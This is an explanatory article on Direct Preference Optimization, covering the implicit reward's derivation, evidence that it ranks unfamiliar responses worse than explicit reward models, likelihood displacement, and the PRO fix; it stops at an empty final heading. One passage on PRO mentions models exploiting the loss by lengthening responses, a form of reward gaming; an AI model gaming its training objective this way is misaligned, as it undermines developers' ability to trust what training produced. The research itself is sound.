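# Why the implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization can fail on unseen responses

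## How DPO turns a language model into a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO trains the language model without a separate scoring model, using a fixed collection of comparisons and an ordinary classification loss.

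A model trained with DPO still defines a score for every possible response to every possible prompt, including responses that were never compared with another. This score, called the implicit reward, depends only on probabilities that the model already computes. It can fit the training comparisons well and still be wrong about responses outside them. Training can also move probability onto such responses, including bad ones. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and much of the disagreement is about exactly how the reward is calculated from the probabilities.

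### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the part of the response that already exists, a neural network computes a vector, the hidden representation of the text so far. The model also stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding. The inner product of the hidden representation with a token's unembedding is that token's logit. A function called the softmax then exponentiates all the logits and divides each result by their sum, which turns them into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its tokens:

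$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_k \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions. In this setting, the policy is the language model. Any particular long response, even a very good one, has a tiny probability. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so a model can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely.

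### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To get from such pairs to scores, both RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams from their match results. It posits a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ behind the judgements and sets the probability that people favour $y_1$ over $y_2$ at

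$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 per cent. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt would not change any prediction, so comparisons can determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, not the absolute level.

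In RLHF, developers fit this model directly. They take a language model, add a linear layer that maps the hidden representation of the full prompt and response to one number, and train the result to make the observed choices likely, which means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. That is an explicit reward model. In a second stage they train the language model itself to maximise

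$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model generates. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. The penalty is there because the reward model is only trustworthy near the text it learned from. This second stage is the laborious part, since the model has to keep generating fresh responses during training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models that have to sit in memory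 at once, against two for DPO.

### The derivation

DPO rests on the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt and write the KL term out. The objective becomes the average, over $y\sim\pi$, of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

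The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. So divide it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and call the result $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The model being trained has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

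$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward shifts these probabilities. At 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. At 0.5, which they used for summarisation, the factor is about 7.

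The formula is hopeless as a recipe, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ responses of length 100 alone. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both members of a preference pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. Subtract one from the other and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of the human choice, written entirely in terms of two language models. DPO now puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the optimal policy stood, and fits it to the pairs by maximum likelihood:

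$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the implicit reward. This is the same loss that trains an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the linear layer's output.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02, the trained model gives it 0.05, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The ratio is 2.5, its natural logarithm is 0.916, and the implicit reward is about 0.092. The reward would be the same if the probabilities were $2\times10^{-40}$ and $5\times10^{-40}$, which are closer to those of real responses. If the rejected response's probability fell from 0.04 to 0.03, its implicit reward would be about −0.029. The margin, which is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, would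 be 0.12, and the loss on this pair would have fallen from 0.693, its value when the two models are identical, to 0.635.

The implicit reward is thus positive when a response has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative when it has become less likely. A response with a positive reward can still be unlikely. For example, if the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, training might change these to 0.03 and 0.15. The implicit reward then ranks the pair correctly, but the model still produces the rejected response five times as often.

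For each pair, a training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss weights both pushes by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order count for more. No other response appears in the gradient, but the probabilities of other responses still change because they depend on the same model parameters and because all the probabilities must add up to one.

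### When DPO and the two-stage method agree

In principle, replacing an explicit reward with DPO's implicit reward loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in exactly one way as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO and two-stage training then have the same optimum, under conditions that no actual training run fully meets.

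One assumption is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no score can reproduce their choices, so there is no true reward for either method to learn.

The derivation also assumes that the language model can express any probability distribution over responses, because the closed-form solution is the best among all such distributions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a model tabular, as if it kept a separate entry for every combination of prompt and response, and they trace several of DPO's failures to real models having far fewer parameters than that. However, DPO and RLHF can be equivalent under weaker assumptions. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and perfect optimisation,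 both methods reach the best achievable result as long as the reward model can express the true reward and the language model can express the optimal policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a result that doesn't require either model to express the truth. If there is no reference model, optimisation is exact, and the reward model and language model cover the same set of reward functions, both methods produce the same policy, though that policy may be wrong.

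The remaining condition is coverage, the extent to which the comparisons include the responses that a model might produce. The equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every response, but training can only be expected to make it right on average over responses like those in the data. For this reason, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call the claim that DPO equals RLHF "folklore" in *The Importance of Online Data*. They show that when pairs are drawn from the reference model, accuracy on average gives a guarantee about the trained model if there is global coverage. This means that, for some constant $C$, no policy under consideration gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. The trained model's shortfall from the optimum is then at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference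 model's own responses. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. RLHF needs a weaker condition, which applies only to policies within a limited KL distance of the reference model.

This condition is very hard to satisfy if the model must also be fully flexible. A model that can express any distribution can put all its probability on the response with the lowest probability under the reference model. Among $10^{500}$ responses, at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-500}$ or less, so $C$ is at least $10^{500}$ and the bound is useless. Making the model less flexible reduces $C$, but the model can then express fewer rewards. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly argues that even if the number of comparisons goes to infinity, it matters which responses they compare, and that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to cover enough of them for the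 largest models.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods optimise the same thing only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This further condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. As a statement about the derivation, their claim looks too strong. The cancellation of $Z(x)$ is algebra and holds whichever response the reference model favours, and in the cases they describe the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response, as they acknowledge. They do establish that DPO can lower its loss and order its rewards correctly while the model still favours the worse response, as in the 0.03 and 0.15 example above.

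### Unseen responses and two ways to fail

Away from these ideal conditions the form of the reward starts to matter. An explicit reward model and an implicit one can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, as Razin, Lin and colleagues stress in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). The difference is in how the number comes out. The explicit model applies its linear layer once, to the hidden representation of the finished response. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens,

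$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_k\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})\big]$$

and so it passes through the unembedding of each particular token. The implicit reward also has a budget: if it goes up for some responses to a prompt, it has to go down for others. An explicit model could raise all its scores at once.

A response can be "unseen" in several senses. Suppose a training prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, the chosen response recommends blotting and cold water, and the rejected one recommends scrubbing with hot water.

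- Another answer to the same prompt might recommend bleach. No pair contains it, so no comparison bears on it directly.
- A rewording of a training answer gives the blotting advice in other words, or in French. The meaning is the same and the tokens are not. When evaluation data differ from training data in this way, the change is a token-level shift.
- An answer to a new prompt might deal with ink on leather, which is close to the training data, or with a bug in a Python program. A change of subject or task like the latter is a domain shift.

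A reward can be accurate in one of these cases and inaccurate in another. For example, one that generalizes well to new questions about laundry may still be inaccurate on a translation. Most test sets consist of new prompts, so they contain few alternative answers to the old prompts.

Two things can also go wrong. One is a wrong ranking, where the reward puts a worse response above a better one. This is usually measured by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, so a reward that gave every response the same score would get 50 per cent. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) bases its theory of generalisation on the same idea of how often a trained model distinguishes the preferred response from the other on future samples. Reports that implicit rewards do worse than explicit ones mostly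 refer to ranking accuracy.

The other failure is that probability moves to bad responses, which changes what the model writes but may not show up in any test of rankings. Suppose training lowers the probabilities of both responses in the earlier pair to 0.01, from reference values of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.04 for the rejected one. The chosen response's probability has halved and the rejected one's has fallen by three quarters, so the margin is positive, about 0.069, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.659. But the two responses have lost a total of 0.04 in probability, which other responses must have gained.

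Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training lowers the preference loss. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Both kinds occurred in their smallest experiments, which used a single prompt and one-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to favour "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens that gained notably were variants such as lower-case "yes", so the answer hardly changed. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

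## The measured gap between implicit and explicit rewards

Researchers began to measure wrong rankings and falling probabilities in early 2024, less than a year after DPO appeared. On new prompts from the same source as the training data, an implicit reward ranks responses about as well as an explicit one. On data from other sources, the implicit reward usually does somewhat worse. Lin, Seto and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024).

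### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues used three small language models already trained to follow instructions: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model twice on the same preference pairs, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO, and repeated this for three datasets: UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged responses from several language models; Arena, about 33,000 conversations in which people compared two chatbots; and HH-RLHF, in which people compared an assistant's replies. They then measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets, including summaries of Reddit posts, answers to questions that required web searches, and Nectar, in which GPT-4 judged chatbots' responses. Nectar takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so some test prompts may also have appeared in training. The figures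 below are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
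| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The two rewards perform almost equally on familiar data, where the implicit reward averages 76.7 per cent accuracy across the nine rows and the explicit reward averages 76.6. On the other datasets, the implicit reward averages 63.5 per cent and the explicit reward 66.3. The explicit reward won 52 per cent of the comparisons on familiar data and over 90 per cent on the rest. Lin and colleagues report that under distribution shift the implicit reward is less accurate by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

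Both rewards lose more than ten points of accuracy on other datasets, so most of the loss does not come from the form of the reward. The implicit reward loses about three points more. This extra loss is the part to explain, and it varies across models and datasets. For Gemma-7B trained on Arena, the gap is one point, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward did better in 4 of the 15 pairings of training set and unfamiliar test set, though never by more than 1.3 points. At worst it trailed by about five points, for example when it trained on HH-RLHF and then ranked responses from Nectar.

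A new dataset usually changes both the prompts and the source of the responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using only Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same annotators had judged. To change the responses, they trained on UltraFeedback, had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers to its validation prompts, and used GPT-4 to judge them. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. However, neither test isolates the effect of new answers to old prompts, because the validation prompts were also new.

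Rafailov and colleagues tested the same shift from Reddit to news in their original DPO paper, but they evaluated generated text. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's news summaries to the human-written ones 36 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The two results are compatible because a model writing a summary samples from its own likely responses, while in a ranking test it scores text from other writers.

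Ranking accuracy matters more directly when the reward is used to label new training data. In iterative DPO, the current model generates several responses to each new prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair for the next round of training. Lin and colleagues ran this procedure on Gemma-2B with eight responses per prompt. They evaluated the resulting models by their length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to GPT-4's. Ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 5.88 to 10.09 per cent. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86 per cent with the explicit reward and to 11.13 per cent with the implicit one.

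The explicit reward added 3.8 points and the implicit reward 1.0, a bigger difference than expected from the accuracy figures. Part of the reason may be that a reward's errors have more chances to affect the result when picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses than when comparing two. The experiment used only one small model and needs repeating on larger ones.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (March 2024) reports an earlier and narrower comparison that complicates the finding that the two rewards are about equally accurate on familiar data. It compares explicit reward models and DPO models at three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries in the same order, with four random seeds. The implicit reward was less accurate on held-out summaries at every size. One possible reason the paper suggests is that a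 linear layer can change a score easily, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect.

Training settings may account for some of the disagreement. The March experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and one pass through the data. Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately and trained DPO for two passes. In their tuning runs on Gemma-7B, the implicit reward's accuracy ranged from 78.1 to 80.5 per cent depending on the settings. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between the two kinds of reward on unfamiliar data, so tuning only one of them could easily make a comparison misleading.

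### Benchmark scores

Public benchmarks show much larger gaps. *RewardBench* (2024), an early leaderboard for reward models, includes a group of older test sets on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. The leading explicit models scored 71 to 75 per cent on that group. Tülu 2 70B, a chat model trained with DPO, scored 52.8 per cent, barely better than guessing. It scored 97.5 per cent on the benchmark's ordinary chat comparisons.

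The gap also appears in newer models. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could recognise which style of response a prompt calls for. Each test item has four responses in different styles. One item includes a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation of it for teenagers, each with a prompt that it suits. The DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 8B ranked 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 62.7 per cent for an explicit reward model built on the same underlying language model and 70.0 per cent for the best model tested, Skywork-Reward-V2. On picking the best of all four responses, where guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, the three scored 31, 39 and 49 per cent.

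These gaps are several times larger than Lin and colleagues' three points, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the reward's form. Developers choose preference data for a dedicated reward model to make it rank well, whereas they choose data for a chat model to make it write well, and its implicit reward is a by-product. A leaderboard compares the finished models, so a difference in score may come from the data, the tuning or the type of reward. Some explicit models on *RewardBench* had trained on the training portions of the older test sets, though other high scorers had not. The comparison between the two Tülu 3 models is better because they share a language model, but they may have been trained on different comparisons. As Lin and colleagues point out, a benchmark that does not control the training data cannot measure how well a reward generalizes to unfamiliar data.

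One benchmark study did hold the preference data fixed, and its result goes the other way. *RM-Bench* (2024) compares explicit and DPO-trained models from the Tülu 2.5 family, with one model of each kind for each of four datasets. Its maths and coding items pair a correct answer from GPT-4o with a wrong one from the same model. All items come in three styles, so that length and formatting do not give the better response away. The implicit reward was more accurate for every training set:

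| Training data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward | Trained model's probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The last column gives the accuracy without the reference model, when the score is just the probability the trained model assigns to the response. Accuracy drops by 6 to 14 points and falls below the explicit reward's. Ranking responses by a DPO model's raw probabilities therefore doesn't test its implicit reward, which is considerably more accurate.

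Lin and colleagues found a similar exception in their own data, so the *RM-Bench* result is hard to dismiss as a fluke. After training on Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward averaged 60.1 per cent on *RewardBench*, against 56.3 for the explicit reward. After training on HH-RLHF, however, the explicit reward led by 68.5 to 61.6. The explicit reward's advantage looks like a real tendency that depends on the training data and the pairs being ranked. Razin and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in 2025 to find out what it depends on.

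### Falling likelihoods

DPO training also often lowers the likelihood of chosen responses along with that of rejected ones.

In April 2024, *From r to Q*, by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, described this effect as well observed and credited a February paper by Pal and colleagues. That paper is the earliest report cited there or in the later papers discussed here, though someone may have noticed the effect before. In March, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* also reported that the implicit rewards and likelihoods of both chosen and rejected summaries generally declined in its DPO runs. In October, Razin and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement and listed six papers that had reported it.

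Implicit rewards during DPO depend partly on whether the model first went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example responses. In *From r to Q*'s runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries fell during DPO when the model had gone through this stage. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the chosen summaries' rewards stayed above zero. But supervised fine-tuning isn't necessary for displacement, since Razin and colleagues found displacement in their single-prompt experiments even with models that had skipped it.

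The chosen response's log-probability does not always fall from the start of training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which it rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's log-probability falls throughout. A measurement early in such a run would show DPO working as expected. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the two responses declines, and warns that this may make responses unlike any in the data more likely.

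Likelihoods can also fall on pairs that the model did not train on. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with DPO and compared the likelihoods of test-set responses before and after. Both the prompts and the responses were new to DPO training. Some responses became more likely, but the average likelihood fell for both chosen and rejected responses.

Yang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the average probability a model gives each token of a text (a geometric average, so one very unlikely token counts heavily). On the chosen responses in UltraFeedback's test set, the DPO model had a perplexity of 18.996, while a model trained with their modified loss, which multiplies the rejected response's reward by 0.95, had a perplexity of 4.475. These correspond to average token probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.22. For a response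 of 100 tokens, the probabilities of the whole response would differ by a factor of roughly $10^{63}$. Both models had been through preference training, so these numbers compare the two losses but do not show how far DPO lowered the chosen responses' probability from its starting point.

When Yang and colleagues raised the multiplier to 0.99, which makes the loss almost identical to DPO's, the chosen responses in the test set were still clearly more likely than under DPO. Ranking accuracy on that set hardly changed.

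## The view that preference pairs leave unseen responses undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so raising or lowering both by the same amount does not change the loss. The other responses the model could give to the prompt do not appear in the formula. According to the first explanation, the implicit reward can fail on unseen responses because a model can fit every comparison perfectly and still set the rewards of the labelled responses anywhere relative to those of the unlabelled ones.

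### Two policies with the same loss

The table gives an example in which a prompt has three possible responses: one chosen, one rejected and one that appears in no pair. It shows their probabilities under a reference model and two trained policies, with the implicit rewards for $\beta=0.1$.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy A, probability | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
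| Policy A, implicit reward | 0.056 | −0.174 | 0.014 |
| Policy B, probability | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Policy B, implicit reward | −0.139 | −0.369 | 0.149 |

Both policies make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so both have a margin of $0.1\times\ln 10 = 0.230$ and a loss of 0.585. But the chosen response has a higher implicit reward than the unseen one under policy A and a lower one under policy B, which produces the unseen response 89 per cent of the time.

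Any policy that keeps the ratio at ten to one has the same loss, however much total probability it gives the pair. If the pair gets less than about 69 per cent, the unseen response has the highest reward.

Policy B is the better model if the unseen response is the best of the three. The comparison contains no information about whether it is, so something else has to determine the choice between the two policies.

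Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They add that DPO's gradient does not correct a fall in the probabilities of both responses. The gradient's weight on a pair approaches zero once the pair's margin is large, even if both probabilities have become tiny. Before DPO, both responses are much more likely than meaningless text, so their probabilities can fall far as the model forgets some of its earlier training.

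*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks how long a printer that prints 17 pages a minute takes to print 200 pages, and both responses correctly answer 12 minutes. DPO training lowered the log-probability of the chosen response from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected response from −43.4 to −443.2. If $\beta$ was 0.1 and the original model served as the reference, the margin was about 29 and the pair's gradient weight about $2\times10^{-13}$. At that weight, the pair had practically stopped contributing to training, although the chosen response, which was correct, had become more than $10^{46}$ times less likely.

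### Splitting the loss in two

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to one part of the loss. Consider two responses, and let $p$ be the probability that people prefer the first and $d$ the difference between the implicit rewards. The expected loss is $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$. Since $\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)=d$, this equals

$$-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)d+\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(d)\big)+\log 2$$

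The KL term compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(d)$. Now average over all pairs of responses drawn from some distribution $\mu$, and halve the average because each pair comes up in both orders. The result has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

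where $s(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats another response, minus one half. Guo and colleagues call the first term the optimizer and the second the regularizer. The optimizer raises the probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers the probability of those that win fewer. The regularizer pulls all the implicit rewards towards one another. It makes no use of the preference labels, so in principle it could include responses that nobody has judged.

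If $\mu$ gives every possible response some weight, the regularizer is zero only when the trained model equals the reference model. It then penalizes lowering the log-probabilities of all the labelled responses equally, because this shifts them relative to all other responses. But in practice DPO estimates both the regularizer and the optimizer term from the labelled pairs alone. The regularizer then contains only differences within those pairs, so an equal drop leaves it unchanged. The drop also leaves the optimizer term unchanged, because the scores $s(y)$ average to zero over the labelled responses.

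Guo and colleagues analyze the case where the optimizer still uses the labelled responses but the regularizer covers all responses. They prove that if an optimum exists and the model can express any distribution, every unlabelled response has the same ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=C$. The ratio is higher than $C$ for responses with a positive score and lower for those with a negative score. For a prompt with a single pair, the chosen response must therefore become more likely than under the reference model, because the ratios average to one over the reference model's responses and the chosen response has the largest. Policy A fits this pattern, but policy B does not.

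However, this method assumes the rewards of unlabelled responses by giving them all the same value, whatever their quality. In the earlier example about red wine on a wool jumper, an unlabelled answer that recommends bleach would score the same as an unlabelled rewording of the good advice. Guo and colleagues show that, at one setting of the method, the new loss is DPO with extra comparisons that treat each labelled response and each unlabelled one as tied. These ties stop the labelled responses from drifting, but they carry no information about which unseen responses are good.

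The full regularizer would also require a sum over every possible response. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), which Guo and colleagues propose, avoids this by treating all the unlabelled responses as one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so computing it takes almost no work. If the optima exist, the labelled responses have the same probabilities as with the full regularizer, and the unlabelled responses have the same total probability. PRO does not determine how that total is divided among them.

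If labelled responses of realistic length have probabilities around $10^{-40}$, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one under both models, so its implicit reward is practically zero. Comparing a labelled response with it amounts to comparing that response's reward with zero. PRO therefore mainly gives the labelled rewards a fixed baseline against which they can rise or fall.

### Tests of PRO

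Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on HH-RLHF and tracked the length of its responses and their win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. Responses became much longer and the win rate fell substantially during training with DPO, while both stayed close to their values at the first evaluation with PRO. PRO also raised the probabilities of preferred responses, as the theory predicts.

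In a second experiment, they trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results over a range of values of $\beta$. The version of PRO for paired data had a length-corrected win rate of 20.2 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.4 per cent for DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a test of science questions, with 61.8 to PRO's 61.3.

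A harder test used single responses labelled desired or undesired, with 99 per cent of the desired ones removed. With the value of $\beta$ that had worked best on the full data, PRO's win rate was only 5.6 per cent and the model repeated meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ tenfold or a hundredfold did not solve the problem. Increasing the regularizer's weight raised the win rate to 57.2 per cent, above the 53.4 per cent that PRO had reached with all the data. The regularizer evidently matters a great deal when training consists mostly of lowering the probability of undesired responses.

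These results support adding an anchor, but they show less clearly what goes wrong in DPO. Guo and colleagues treat growing response length as a sign that the model is exploiting the loss. By their account, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) should be free of underdetermination because it learns from individual labels rather than contrasting paired responses. Yet the average length of its responses grew from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.64 points. Guo and colleagues explain KTO's result separately, so longer responses alone do not identify the cause. The experiments also measure what the trained models write, not whether their implicit rewards rank unseen responses correctly.

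### What adding up to one implies

The probabilities of all responses must add up to one, which places some limit on the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues use this in *From r to Q* to argue that likelihoods should fall during DPO. Averaging the implicit reward over the reference model's own responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

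This average is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and negative as soon as they differ. In the three-response example it is −0.045 for policy A and −0.173 for policy B.

The KL divergence here is in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF's penalty, which averages over the trained model's responses. The average implicit reward over those responses is positive or zero. The implicit reward therefore tends to be positive for the trained model's responses and negative for the reference model's.

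The chosen responses can still rise when the average is negative, as under policy A. But developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If this gives the reference model's responses the same distribution as the chosen ones, the average over the chosen responses equals the average in the equation. It must then become negative, and Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the training data "in favor of extrapolated responses". This fits the runs described earlier, in which the chosen summaries' rewards fell after fine-tuning and stayed above zero without it.

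Song and colleagues object to the premise because they consider it more natural to assume that the reference model generates both responses in each pair before anyone judges them. Under that assumption, the equation restricts the average over chosen and rejected responses together, so the chosen ones can gain probability if the rejected ones lose enough. Razin and colleagues found that displacement also occurs without fine-tuning, which is another reason to think the argument covers only some cases. Even where the argument applies, the equation does not show which responses gain the probability.

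### Missing coverage

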